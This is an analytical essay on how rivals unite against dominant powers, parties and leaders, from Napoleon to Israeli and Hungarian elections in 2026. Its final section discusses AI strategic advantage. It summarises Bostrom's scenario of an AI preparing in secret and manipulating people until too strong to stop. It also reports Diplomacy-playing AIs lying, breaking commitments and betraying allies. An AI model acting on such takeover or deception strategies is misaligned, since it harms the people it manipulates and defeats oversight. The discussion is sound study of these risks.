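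European states did balance against France before 1813, often at great risk, but they seldom did it together. Austria, Prussia and Russia did not all fight France at the same time until August 1813. Napoleon's main advantage was that he could defeat one or two of them before the others were ready, and then offer a separate peace. This took both military and political skill, but he handled the politics of Hanover badly.

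A counter-coalition does not need anyone as skilled as the leader if it can fight mostly where the leader is absent. By 1813, Napoleon had lost most of his army in Russia, and his opponents had learned how to fight him. Under a plan they agreed on at Trachenberg in July, any allied army that faced Napoleon himself would retreat while the others attacked his marshals' forces. They did not always follow it, and he beat them at Dresden in August. But they defeated several of his subordinates over the next few weeks and then beat Napoleon at Leipzig in October.

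The allies still had to avoid being split. In November 1813 they offered Napoleon a peace that would have kept France's frontier on the Rhine, but he delayed until they withdrew the offer. They were negotiating with him again early in 1814 when Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia signed the Treaty of Chaumont, dated 1 March. Each promised to keep 150,000 men in the field and not to make a separate peace. Britain also agreed to pay the other three £5 million that year, split equally. The alliance was to last 20 years, to protect them from France after the war as well.

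Most of the earlier coalitions had ended because members made separate peace. The treaty discouraged this, since a member that did so would lose its subsidy and break a public promise to three powers whose armies were nearby. But the allies were already fighting inside France when they signed it, so it cannot explain how they got that far. They took Paris at the end of the month and Napoleon abdicated in April, which left little time to test the treaty.

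In the Treaty of Chaumont of 1814, Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia committed to a 20-year alliance against France, but they fell out once they no longer feared Napoleon. In January 1815 Britain and Austria signed a secret alliance with defeated France against Prussia and Russia because they disagreed about Poland and Saxony. Napoleon then escaped from Elba and returned to power in March. Within a week of his reaching Paris, the four allies renewed their promise to supply 150,000 men each. The existing treaty gave them terms they could readopt at once.

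### The United States since 1991

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States had far more than a third of the great powers' military strength. No coalition formed against it, although the European record suggested that one would. Many states joined the Americans instead, and NATO grew from 16 members in 1991 to 32 in 2024. Christopher Layne, a political scientist who had predicted in the 1990s that new great powers would emerge as counterweights, later admitted that this prediction and a similar one by Waltz were wrong. He still thought that the reasoning was sound and that China's rise might gradually be confirming it.

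Levy and Thompson say the lack of balancing against the United States was never a puzzle, because balance-of-power theory applies to continental systems and the United States is a global sea power whose rivals did not fear annexation. Fiammenghi argues that a state might escape balancing because it has become too strong for any coalition to defeat. These explanations lead to different expectations as China grows. If American strength discouraged opposition, a coalition becomes more likely once it has a chance of winning. If America's lack of interest in their territory reassured other states, they may keep accepting its lead even when they could challenge it.

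Some scholars thought balancing had begun in a milder form. T. V. Paul defined soft balancing as tacit cooperation, short of a formal alliance, against a threatening or rising power. States might hold joint exercises, build up their arms modestly or work together in international institutions. The main example was the opposition of France, Germany and Russia to the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Josef Joffe, a German commentator, said they wanted to constrain American power, not to save Saddam Hussein. Walt warned that successful soft balancing might lead to more serious balancing.

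Brooks and Wohlforth (2005), in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*, object that governments often obstruct the United States for ordinary reasons: economic interest, regional security, disagreement over a policy and domestic politics. An action counts as soft balancing only if the government would not have taken it had the United States been less powerful. They compared these explanations in four cases: Russian help for Iran's nuclear programme, Russia's partnerships with China and India, military cooperation within the European Union, and the opposition to the Iraq war. They found no evidence that American power itself had influenced what the other major powers did.

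Earlier disputes support their caution. In the 1960s France left NATO's military command and bought large amounts of gold from the US Treasury, and America's main European allies refused to help it in Vietnam. Observers saw these as quarrels among allies because the Soviet Union was an obvious example of a real opponent. Without such a rival, the same behaviour can look like the start of a coalition.

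Their test is hard to meet, though, because leaders usually have several motives and nobody can observe what France would have done in 2003 if the United States had been weaker. The presidents of France, Russia and China sometimes said that they wanted a world with several centres of power. This is some evidence that American strength concerned them, even if saying so was also popular. In any case, their opposition had little practical effect. It denied the United States the Security Council's support but did not prevent the invasion of Iraq.

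### Responses to American pressure in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the United States gave other countries much stronger reasons to cooperate against it. President Trump announced tariffs on imports from nearly every country in April, and he repeatedly demanded that Denmark give up Greenland. Most governments nevertheless bargained with Washington separately. The European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs but suspended them, and in July it accepted a 15% American tariff on most of its exports. Japan accepted the same rate that month and promised to invest $550 billion in the United States. China retaliated with tariffs and restrictions on rare earth exports, but it acted alone.

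States agreed more easily on joint statements than on joint action. The BRICS group, which includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, criticised unilateral tariffs at its summit in July 2025. Its declaration did not name the United States or require members to retaliate if the Americans raised tariffs on one of them.

European governments made more substantial commitments on defence. In May 2025 the European Union adopted a law creating a fund to lend up to €150 billion for buying weapons, and in June NATO's members pledged to raise defence and related spending to 5% of GDP by 2035. This spending could eventually make Europe more independent of the United States, but the main stated threat was Russia, and Trump himself had demanded the NATO increase. Brooks and Wohlforth cite John Mearsheimer's 2001 argument that American allies were becoming more independent because they feared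 the United States might be unreliable. Much of Europe's rearmament fits that explanation better than a fear of American domination.

Greenland was different because the United States was demanding an ally's territory. Several European countries sent small groups of soldiers there in January 2026, and Trump threatened eight countries with new tariffs. European leaders discussed retaliation, and he withdrew the threat within days. By Levy and Thompson's reasoning, a demand for land should alarm other states more than a tariff does, and this one did produce a more united response. But the deployments were tiny, and Trump also faced pressure to back down from financial markets and politicians in Washington.

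In the same month the European Union signed a trade agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur and concluded negotiations on another with India. Such agreements are binding once ratified, and they reduce the damage from American tariffs by opening other markets. They do not oblige the parties to defend each other against the United States, or even to join in retaliating against it.

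## Opposition alliances against parties and leaders who keep winning

Parties that lose to a dominant rival can usually try again at the next election, a chance that few of Qin's neighbours had. But unlike governments at war, party leaders who form an alliance promise each other votes that their supporters may refuse to cast.

### When the incumbent cheats

Much of the research is on competitive authoritarian regimes, where elections are regular and contested but the incumbent uses intimidation and fraud to win them. *Liberalizing Electoral Outcomes in Competitive Authoritarian Regimes* (Howard and Roessler, 2006) examined about 50 such elections between 1990 and 2002 and found that they were much more likely to lead to a less authoritarian government when the opposition had formed a coalition.

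Daniel arap Moi won Kenya's 1992 presidential election with about 36% of the vote because his opponents divided the rest, and he won again in 1997 with about 40%. In 2002 most of the opposition united behind Mwai Kibaki, who beat Moi's chosen successor by 62% to 31%. But other things had changed too. The constitution barred Moi from running again, and several leading members of his party had left because they objected to his choice of successor, with some of them joining Kibaki.

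Rivals are more likely to form an alliance when they can see that the incumbent is vulnerable. In *Opposition Coalitions and Democratization by Election* (2013), Michael Wahman studied 251 authoritarian elections in 86 countries and found that coalitions were more likely where the opposition had a realistic chance of winning. Comparing success rates with and without a coalition therefore exaggerates what coalitions achieve.

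A hypothetical example shows how large the exaggeration could be. Suppose that in 100 elections, 40 incumbents are vulnerable and lose half the time, while 60 are secure and lose 5% of the time. Coalitions don't change these odds, but rivals form them against 20 of the vulnerable incumbents and only 5 of the secure ones. The opposition would then win 41% of the elections in which it had a coalition and 17% of the others. Someone who saw only those two figures would think that uniting more than doubled the opposition's chances.

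Wahman still thinks coordinated parties are more likely to win, but he argues that their alliances change who governs more than they change the regime. He finds that any democratic improvement is short-lived and mostly limited to cases where the opposition wins.

Donno (2013), in *Elections and Democratization in Authoritarian Regimes*, separates competitive regimes from hegemonic ones, where the ruling party wins by huge margins. Of the 177 elections in her data, from 1990 to 2007, 25 led to electoral democracy, 18 of them in competitive regimes. She argues that a weaker incumbent makes electoral democracy more likely only if an opposition coalition or foreign governments put pressure on the regime. If she is right, the effects of incumbent weakness and opposition unity depend on each other. But politicians can judge an incumbent's weakness much more precisely than her two categories measure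 it, so some of the apparent effect of coalitions may still be due to weakness.

### Whether voters follow their leaders

An alliance may also lose votes that its members would have won separately. Suppose the ruling party has 42% of the vote, and two opposition parties have 33% and 25%. If they agree on a candidate from the larger one and keep all their supporters, the alliance would win by 58 to 42. If supporters of the smaller party stay at home instead, the lead disappears once they make up 16% of the electorate. If they switch to the ruling party, 8% is enough, because each switch also adds a vote to the other side. The alliance would therefore fail if about a third of the smaller party's supporters preferred the ruling party to their own party's new partner.

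Jennifer Gandhi and Elvin Ong studied this problem in *Committed or Conditional Democrats?* (2019), using a survey experiment in Malaysia. One coalition had governed the country since independence in 1957, and its opponents ranged from secular parties to Islamists. They found that opposition supporters' willingness to vote for an allied party depended partly on which partner they expected to dominate the government if the alliance won.

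Malaysia's opposition alliance won the 2018 election under Mahathir Mohamad, who had been prime minister for the ruling coalition for 22 years. His new party won only 13 of the alliance's 113 seats, but the larger parties had agreed to make him prime minister, which reassured Malay voters who distrusted those parties. That choice also gave his small party the power to bring down the government, which fell when the party left the alliance in February 2020.

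### How large victories protected Mexico's PRI

Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party, or PRI, held the presidency from 1929 to 2000, at first under other names. It usually won far more votes than it needed, often with the help of fraud. Under Riker's size principle, such a party should have shed members until it was close to a bare majority. The political scientist Beatriz Magaloni argues in *Voting for Autocracy* (2006) that the surplus protected the PRI from its main danger, which was that ambitious politicians might leave and take their followers with them. Huge victories persuaded these politicians that they would lose if they left.

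Suppose a popular governor could take 15 points of the vote with him if he left his party. If the party normally wins by 75 to 25, it would still win by 60 to 40, even if every other opponent backed him. If it normally wins by 60 to 40, it would fall to 45 and lose to a united opposition.

Because the PRI's coalition was so large, each member also got a smaller share of the jobs and contracts. If shares are equal, a member of a coalition of 75 would get about 50% more in a coalition of 51. But a member who leaves to build the smaller coalition gets nothing if the attempt fails, so leaving is worthwhile only if the attempt has at least a 68% chance of success. Riker's argument relied on a majority within the coalition acting together, but Mexican politicians who wanted a larger share could not count on finding enough others to leave with them.

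Magaloni adds that large majorities let the PRI change the constitution and the electoral rules without help from other parties. The PRI also rewarded places that voted for it and withheld money from those that did not. If only one town elected an opposition mayor, it could expect to lose funding, so voters who disliked the PRI had reason to wait until others were ready to vote against it too.

This protection depended on the PRI continuing to look unbeatable. In the 1980s a debt crisis reduced living standards and left the government with less to distribute. Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas, a former PRI governor and the son of a president, left the party in 1987 after it refused to open up its choice of presidential candidate. The official count in the 1988 presidential election gave him 31% and the PRI just over half, but many Mexicans believed the PRI had stolen the election. The PRI no longer had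 the two-thirds majority in Congress needed to amend the constitution, so it negotiated with the conservative National Action Party, or PAN. These negotiations made it harder for the PAN to work with Cárdenas's supporters on the left.

The PAN and the left discussed a joint candidate for the 2000 election but could not agree on how to choose one. The PAN's Vicente Fox won anyway, with 42.5% to the PRI's 36% and nearly 17% for the left's candidate, Cárdenas. Some left-wing voters chose Fox because he had a better chance of winning. Mexico elects whichever presidential candidate gets the most votes in a single round, so Fox did not need a majority or the left's agreement. By then the PRI had lost control of the body that ran elections.

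### Israel in 2021: one vote more than Netanyahu

Benjamin Netanyahu was Israel's prime minister continuously from 2009 to 2021, but his Likud party usually won about a quarter of the seats or less, so he relied on finding partners. Many of the politicians who removed him had once worked for him. Naftali Bennett had been his chief of staff, Avigdor Liberman had run his office, and Gideon Saar had been his cabinet secretary. Hume noticed that former friends also often joined the alliances against leading Greek states.

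After the election of March 2021, Israel's fourth in two years, Likud had 30 of the 120 seats and its firm allies had another 22. Eight other parties had 62 between them. They included the left-wing Meretz, Bennett's right-wing Yamina and Ra'am, an Islamist party that represented Arab citizens. They agreed on little except that Netanyahu, who was on trial for corruption, should leave office. His record as a coalition partner made it easier for them to unite against him. In 2020 he had promised Benny Gantz, a former army chief whose party was now one of the eight, that they would take turns as prime minister, but their government fell over the budget before Gantz's turn came.

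Bennett got the most for joining the coalition. His party, Yamina, had seven seats, but one of its members refused to support the deal, so it brought only about a tenth of the coalition's seats. Under Gamson's law it would have received about a tenth of the ministries. Instead Bennett became prime minister, and Yair Lapid, whose party had 17 seats, agreed to wait until 2023 for his turn. The right-wing partners also got as many cabinet votes as the others, despite having far fewer seats. Every partner, including Lapid's party, could say that the coalition would fail without it. But Bennett also had an offer from Netanyahu to serve first as prime minister in a rotation between them.

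Parliament approved the new government on 13 June 2021 by 60 votes to 59, with one member of Ra'am abstaining. The partners put off most questions about the Palestinians and religion. They passed the country's first budget in more than three years and approved about 30 billion shekels for Arab communities, a priority for Ra'am.

With 61 members, the coalition had no spare votes. Even if each member had only a 2% chance of leaving in a given year, the chance of at least one leaving that year would have been about 71%. Idit Silman, the coalition's whip, left in April 2022 after a dispute over bringing leavened bread into hospitals during Passover, which left the two sides with 60 seats each. She later became a minister under Netanyahu.

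Likud then used an issue that divided the coalition. In June the government needed to renew the regulations that apply Israeli law to settlers in the West Bank. Likud supported the regulations but voted against renewing them because it expected some of the coalition's Arab members to do the same. Two of them did, and the bill failed by 58 votes to 52. Another member of Yamina withdrew his support a week later. Bennett and Lapid decided to call an election before their opponents could force one, and Lapid became caretaker prime minister on 1 July.

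Netanyahu's bloc won 64 seats in November 2022 with slightly less than half the vote. A party needs 3.25% of the national vote to enter parliament. Meretz got 3.16%, and the Arab party Balad, which had recently split from its allies, got 2.9%. Both won no seats, although merging with other lists might have saved them. Some of the parties that had combined in parliament to remove Netanyahu, when they needed every seat, refused to run together in this election, although they again had no votes to spare.

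### Israel in 2026: a majority that could not agree to govern

In the election of 27 October 2026, Netanyahu's bloc fell to 53 seats. The Indian Express' *Israel election results 2026* (2026) gives 48 seats to the opposition bloc, led by the former army chief Gadi Eisenkot, and 19 to two Arab-led parties, the Joint List with 11 and Ra'am with 8. Arab-led parties had won 10 in 2022. They gained partly because three Arab factions ran together as the Joint List, which kept Balad's votes from being lost to the electoral threshold, and partly because of anger at the government.

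Netanyahu's opponents therefore had 67 of the 120 seats. All 67 recommended that Eisenkot get the first chance to form a government, as Azulay (2026) reported in *After meeting Netanyahu, Herzog to task Eisenkot with forming government*. With Arab votes, Eisenkot's bloc also took the lead in parliament and began to reverse some of Netanyahu's changes to the judiciary. But The Jerusalem Post's *Gadi Eisenkot receives Knessset mandate from President Isaac Herzog* (2026) points out that the Arab parties' recommendations did not commit them to joining his coalition. Several of his Jewish partners had also promised voters that they would not govern with Arab parties.

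An Israeli government can take office if more members vote for it than against it, so Eisenkot could win with fewer than 61 votes if enough members abstained. *Build your own coalition* (Rosenberg, 2026) works through the possibilities, which depended largely on Ra'am, the Joint List and United Torah Judaism (UTJ), a seven-seat ultra-Orthodox party in Netanyahu's outgoing coalition.

| Who supports Eisenkot's bloc | Who abstains | Vote |
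|---|---|---|
| Nobody else | UTJ, Ra'am and the Joint List | 48–46 |
| Ra'am | Joint List | 56–53 |
| UTJ | Ra'am and the Joint List | 55–46 |
| UTJ and Ra'am | Nobody | 63–57 |

The last line assumes that the Joint List votes against the government. Eisenkot would still win, so this is the only arrangement in the table that does not depend on the Joint List.

On 1 December Eisenkot announced agreements with all his partners, including Bennett, who was now running on a joint list with Lapid. The next evening Bennett said he would not support a minority government that relied on the Joint List. He warned that such a government "will collapse in a short time", according to *Eisenkot's path to ousting Netanyahu narrows as coalition ally sets new demand* (2026). What happened to his own government gave him some reason to think so. He had also been holding quiet talks with Netanyahu about a unity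 government.

Lubell (2026) reported in *Israel's Eisenkot back on track in bid to oust Netanyahu* that by the following morning, all six other members of Bennett's party had broken with him and said they would negotiate with Eisenkot themselves. In 2022 a few members of Bennett's party had brought down a government by leaving it, but this time the party stayed without him. The six had not promised to vote for every government Eisenkot might propose. But if only Bennett abstained, the arrangement in the first line of the table would still succeed by 47 votes to 46.

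Including UTJ would give Eisenkot a safer margin, but UTJ wanted to protect religious students from conscription. Bennett and Liberman had both campaigned on drafting more of the ultra-Orthodox, and Yair Golan, leader of the left-wing Democrats, had said he would not sit with ultra-Orthodox parties. i24NEWS's *التطورات السياسية في إسرائيل لتشكيل حكومة 3.12.2026* (2026) described a proposed deal that would exempt religious students by law while gradually raising ultra-Orthodox enlistment to 50% of the relevant age group. Eisenkot's legal adviser warned that the deal would not stand. As in Groseclose and Snyder's model, the extra seats would make it harder for one or two defections to bring down the government, but only if the deal brought in more members than it drove out.

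Netanyahu tried to divide his opponents with a better offer. On 28 November he proposed a unity government in which Eisenkot would be prime minister first (JNS, *Netanyahu offers Eisenkot first turn as prime minister in unity government*, 2026). Unlike Gantz, Eisenkot would not have to trust Netanyahu to hand over the office, but he would still have to trust him not to bring down the government early. Eisenkot accused Likud of drawing out the talks to use up his time, split his bloc and force another election (The Times of Israel, *Eisenkot says he aims to form government within 8 days left*).

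Delay favoured Netanyahu because he would stay on as caretaker prime minister, possibly for months, unless his rivals reached a deal to replace him. On 4 December Eisenkot was still negotiating with UTJ, according to The Times of Israel's *Amid marathon coalition negotiations, Eisenkot meets with Herzog for update* (2026). Eisenkot's time to form a government was due to run out two days later, though the president could give him another 14 days. After that the president could give Netanyahu a turn, and if nobody succeeded there would be a new election.

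Netanyahu's opponents had thus denied him a majority but had not yet replaced him. Their 67 seats were much less useful because some parties refused to work with others. This refusal had much the same effect as that of the voters who would not forgive party D in the five-party parliament. If Eisenkot did win a confidence vote, however, the rules would help him stay in office. Parliament can replace a sitting government by a vote of no confidence only if 61 members support a specific alternative, so a government that took office by 48 votes to 46 could survive for some time if its opponents disagreed about what should follow it.

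### Hungary in 2022: six parties and fewer votes

Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party won four Hungarian elections in a row from 2010 to 2022 and rewrote the electoral rules after the first. Voters elect 106 of parliament's 199 members in single-member constituencies and the other 93 from party lists, according to Xinhua's *Hungary's Tisza party wins parliamentary elections, defeating Orban's ruling coalition* (2026). Since 2014 each constituency has had only one round of voting, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Under the earlier system, opposition parties could run separately in the first round, see who did best and withdraw the others before the second. The new system required them to decide which candidates to withdraw before anyone had voted.

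In 2018, Hungary's opposition parties mostly failed to run joint candidates. Fidesz won 49% of the list vote and two-thirds of the seats, although the five main opposition lists together won about 46%. The next year, opposition parties agreed on joint candidates in local elections and won Budapest and several other cities, which gave them reason to believe that unity would work nationally too. A 2020 law also made it harder for small parties to run separate national lists by requiring each party to field candidates in at least 71 constituencies.

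Six Hungarian opposition parties formed an alliance for the 2022 election. They included socialists, liberals, greens and Jobbik, which had started on the far right. They held a primary to choose one candidate in each constituency and one for prime minister. Péter Márki-Zay, a conservative mayor, won the nomination for prime minister. The primary let the alliance choose a leader without a bargain among the party leaders, but Márki-Zay had no party of his own to support him.

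| Election | Fidesz's list vote | Fidesz's seats | Its main opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 49% | 133 | Five lists, about 46% together |
| 2022 | 54% | 135 | One list of six parties, 34% |
| 2026 | 37% | 52 | Tisza, 55% |

The alliance won about 12 points less than its members had won separately four years earlier. Jobbik seems to have lost the most supporters, as many of its former voters disliked its left-wing partners and chose Fidesz or the far-right Our Homeland, which was founded after the 2018 election and won 6% of the vote. Gandhi and Ong's experiment gives reason to worry about such voters, who would rather lose with their own side than win with a partner they dislike.

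The alliance had other difficulties. Russia invaded Ukraine less than six weeks before the vote, and Fidesz told voters that the opposition would drag Hungary into the war. The six opposition parties struggled to give a single answer. Fidesz also controlled much of the media. These disadvantages make it hard to know how many votes the opposition lost because of the alliance itself. But Fidesz won 54% of the vote, so uniting every opposition voter behind one list would no longer have been enough to defeat it.

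### Hungary in 2026: one challenger

Orbán lost the election of 12 April 2026 to Tisza, a party led by Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider who had publicly turned against the government only two years before. *Breaking the Spell* (2026), by the campaign group D-Hub, reports that Tisza won 55.3% of the vote and 141 seats, enough to amend the constitution, while Fidesz won 36.7% and 52 seats. Our Homeland kept its six seats, and no other party entered parliament.

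In this election, opposition voters moved to Magyar's party, Tisza, without a coalition of parties. Magyar had refused to ally with the older opposition parties, whose poor reputation might have driven away the conservative voters he needed. Voters had been able to see which party others were moving to since June 2024, when Tisza won about 30% in the European Parliament election and the next opposition list won 8%. That election allocated seats proportionally, so people could try out a new party without helping Fidesz win a constituency. By the time they had to choose a single challenger, there was little doubt that it would be Tisza. Party leaders did some of the coordinating too, as when Momentum, one of the six parties in the 2022 alliance, decided not to run.

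Uniting opposition voters behind one party mattered a great deal under Hungary's rules. If Tisza's voters had split 35 to 20 between two parties in every constituency, Fidesz could have won most of them with 37%. But opposition voters had also united behind one list in 2022 and lost, so unity alone was not enough. The larger change was that Fidesz lost 17 points of support. D-Hub credits Magyar with bringing together opposition voters, people who had not voted before and disappointed Fidesz supporters. He focused on living costs and corruption, visited more than 700 towns and villages, and built over 2,500 local groups. Turnout rose by more than nine points from 2022 to 79%. D-Hub works with activists, so it naturally emphasises organising. A weak economy and 16 years of the same government also gave voters reasons to leave Fidesz, and it is impossible to tell from the election how much each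 of these contributed.

Having one challenger also left Orbán with fewer ways to divide the opposition. He could not offer a ministry to a junior partner or find an issue on which two allied parties had made opposite promises. Magyar did not have to give away the premiership, as Lapid had done in Israel. But the opposition now depended on one man, and a scandal or an arrest might have left it without a leader, much as the alliance against Qin lost its general in 247 BC.

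The older opposition parties lost the most. No left-wing or liberal party has a seat in the new parliament, and their former voters have no guarantee that Tisza will represent them. In a coalition, those parties could have demanded policies or ministries in return for their support, but voters who switch parties individually cannot easily bargain with their new party.

The electoral rules Fidesz designed gave the largest party, whichever it was, a larger share of seats than of votes. Fidesz won 68% of the seats with 54% of the vote in 2022, and Tisza won 71% with 55% in 2026. Tisza can now change those rules by itself, but it benefits from them, and D-Hub asks whether it will reform them. Orbán still leads Fidesz, which re-elected him in June despite pressure from some former loyalists to retire, according to Jutarnji list's *Orban se nakon sloma vratio u velikom stilu* (2026).

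## Whether machine advice could keep an actor ahead of its rivals

Napoleon's handling of Hanover helped drive Prussia into war, and Netanyahu's failed bargain with Gantz made it easier for his opponents to unite. A better strategist might have avoided both mistakes. Some writers on artificial intelligence expect machines to become far better strategists than any human. If they are right, a leader who followed a machine's advice might become dominant before rivals united.

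In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the kind of lead this would require. He calls it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination. He also lists six abilities that could help an AI gain one, and two of them are political. According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading-group guide to the book, strategizing is useful for "achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition". Social manipulation would let an AI recruit human supporters and persuade governments to do what it wants. An AI with only some of these abilities might use them to get the rest, according to the guide. For example, one that was good at AI research could improve its own social skills.

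Bostrom is mainly worried about an AI that pursues its own goals rather than one that advises a politician. In his scenario, the AI prepares in secret and acts openly only when it is too strong to need secrecy, so rivals never see a run of victories that might alarm them. A politician can't hide a run of election wins and treaties. Several of the other abilities Bostrom describes, such as hacking and inventing new technology, would also give an actor more resources, whereas a repeat winner has to do well without them. His argument therefore gives more support to the power of an AI with all these abilities than to the power of good political advice.

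### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argues that an actor can take over a region without first being stronger than everyone else in it combined. He cites three cases from the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with roughly 500 soldiers and took the Aztec capital two years later. Francisco Pizarro had fewer than 200 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532, although Atahualpa had about 40,000 troops nearby. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, but he seized Goa and Malacca as part of a Portuguese plan to control trade in the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo concludes that a small force with slightly better technology and more cunning can defeat one thousands of times its size. He chose three men from the same period because he thought luck or individual genius was unlikely to explain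 all three successes.

But the conquerors had other advantages. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, a textbook extract, says historians have emphasised the conquerors' boldness, firepower and horses, and the divisions within both empires. Smallpox also killed thousands of people in the Aztec capital, and Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* says it contributed as much to the city's fall as military resources and strategy did. An epidemic had probably also killed the previous Inca emperor and his chosen heir, and their deaths led to the civil war that Atahualpa had just won when Pizarro arrived.

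Kokotajlo replies that even if disease had reduced the empires' strength by nine-tenths, they would still have been vastly stronger than the Spaniards. But an empire that loses its ruler, his heir and many of its officials may no longer be able to act together, so its power could fall much further than its population. His better reply is that Afonso had no epidemic to help him.

Local divisions matter most for a theory of counter-coalitions. Tens of thousands of people from Tlaxcala and other cities fought beside Cortés because they hated the Aztecs, the region's leading power, and saw him as a useful partner against them. The conquest of Mexico is therefore partly a case of a counter-coalition that won, after which one of its members came to rule the rest. Pizarro also found local allies on his way to the Inca capital.

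Afonso's rivals Egypt, Gujarat and Calicut had already joined forces against the Portuguese, who destroyed their combined fleet at Diu in 1509, a few months before Afonso became governor. The Portuguese won with better ships and guns, not by dividing their enemies. Afonso also never completed his plan, because he failed to take Aden in 1513 and so could not close the Red Sea route.

These cases show that an actor can begin a conquest without having more power than its opponents. But all three men had superior weapons, so the cases can't show what superior political skill would achieve by itself. Some similar expeditions failed. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched about 300 men into Florida, and only four of them reached Mexico.

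### Twenty gains without a counter-coalition

A simple calculation shows what a good adviser would have to achieve. Suppose an actor needs 20 separate gains to reach preponderance, and each has the same chance, h, of provoking an effective counter-coalition that ends its run. If these risks are independent, its chance of success is

(1 − h)^20.

| Chance that each gain provokes an effective counter-coalition | Chance of making all 20 gains |
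|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90% |
| 1% | 82% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 10% | 12% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why machine advice might matter. Advice that cut the risk from 5% to 1% would more than double the actor's chance of success, although almost nobody would notice the difference in a single contest. To have a better than even chance, the actor needs to keep the risk below about 3.4% through every change of government and every unforeseen crisis.

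The actor could try to shorten the process by making ten gains, each twice as large. If that doubles the risk of each one from 5% to 10%, the chance of success hardly changes, at 35%. If rivals find large gains much more alarming and the risk rises to 20%, the chance falls to 11%. If they barely notice the difference and the risk rises only to 7.5%, the chance improves to 46%. Small steps are therefore better when rivals react strongly to large ones, and large steps are better when any gain will cause trouble. Qin took small steps until it was stronger than all its rivals together, and then took large ones.

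Assuming a constant risk probably overstates the actor's chances. With each victory, rivals have more evidence from which to detect skill, and more of them have been harmed. Suppose the risk starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point with each gain, reaching 20% at the twentieth. The actor then has a 57% chance of making the first ten gains but, if it succeeds, only an 18% chance of making the next ten. Its chance of making all 20 is about 10%, so an adviser with an excellent record over ten contests could easily fail over 20.

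The risk may fall again near the end, once rivals can no longer win, as in Fiammenghi's account. Suppose it is 2% for each of the first seven gains, 15% for each of the next seven and 2% for each of the last six. The actor then has a 25% chance of success. Halving the risk for the middle seven gains would raise that chance to 45%, while halving it for all the others would raise it only to 28%. So the actor needs good advice most when rivals are alarmed and still strong enough to stop it, which is also when they have most reason to seek such advice themselves.

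The calculation is too harsh in treating any counter-coalition as fatal, since Napoleon and Qin both went on winning after some defeats. If each attempt has a 5% risk of provoking a counter-coalition, the chance of provoking no more than one in 20 attempts is 74%. A leader strong enough to survive a defeat can therefore manage with a worse adviser than a leader who would lose everything.

### Machines that play Diplomacy

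The board game Diplomacy comes close to testing these ideas. Seven players control the European powers of the early twentieth century and compete for 34 supply centres, which support their armies and fleets. Anyone who holds 18, a bare majority, wins outright. Players negotiate in private before most turns, then reveal their orders at the same time. The game has no dice, and players don't have to keep their promises. A player usually needs somebody else's help to advance, so the game rewards players who can find partners and tell when they are lying.

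In 2022 Meta published results for Cicero, a program that combined a language model with a separate system for planning moves. Cicero had played 40 games against people in an anonymous online league. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it finished in the top tenth of participants who had played more than one game. Seven equally good players would each average about 14%.

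Anonymity probably helped Cicero a great deal. Its opponents did not know that they were playing a machine, and they could not easily tell whether a player offering an alliance had won the previous game. Someone whom Cicero betrayed in one game could not recognise it in the next and warn the others. The results therefore show how well a strong player does when it begins each contest without a reputation, which a repeat winner in politics can seldom do.

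For *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues later ran two dozen games between Cicero and people, with more than 200 hours of human play. Cicero consistently outplayed the humans, but the researchers concluded that it relied on strategy and had difficulty with deception and persuasion. Its success came more from choosing good moves than from building alliances, which in politics is closer to the skill of a general than that of a coalition-builder.

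Cicero did deceive people, however. *AI Deception* (2023) describes a game in which it made a commitment that it never intended to keep. In another, Cicero, playing Austria, attacked Russia after the two had agreed not to fight. The person playing Russia told it, "I think now you're just obviously a threat to everyone". After a technical failure caused a ten-minute absence, Cicero lied that it had been on the phone with a girlfriend. Both accounts of Cicero can be true, because a player may lie often without being good at it. The Russian player's complaint shows that a betrayal can cause alarm within a single game, even if anonymity keeps the warning from reaching the next one.

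*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes software that lets ordinary language models play the full game of Diplomacy, including negotiation, without special training. Larger models did best, but smaller ones played adequately. *DipLLM* (2025) reports on a language model trained specifically for Diplomacy, which played a version without messages, controlling one country while copies of another program controlled the other six. Its average score was 23.0%, well above the average for a player, and it won 22.3% of its games, but it was knocked out more often than it won, in 27.4% of games. Much stronger language models have appeared since both tests, so neither shows how well current ones would do.

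There is much less evidence on whether players unite against a leader. Duffy described one case in the newsletter Every in June 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to winning a game when OpenAI's o3 organised a secret coalition against it. To build the coalition, o3 persuaded Gemini's ally, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, to join by promising a four-way draw, which the rules did not allow. After they stopped Gemini, o3 betrayed Claude and won. As in Mexico, the most skilful member of the counter-coalition became the next leader. But this was one game, and Gemini's opponents were reacting to its position on the board, which any player could see.

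To find out whether a reputation for skill causes opposition, researchers would need to have the same strong player compete both anonymously and under a known name. They could then compare how often two or more neighbours attacked it in each case when it held the same number of centres. The published results for Cicero concentrate on its scores and messages and do not make this comparison. They show that a machine can outplay people at a game of alliances, but not how much of its lead it would keep once the other players knew which player was the strong one.

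### Persuading people and keeping partners

Machines have become much better at persuasion since Cicero. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared several AI models with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. In most of the experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and were paid to prepare. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points more than these debaters did. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

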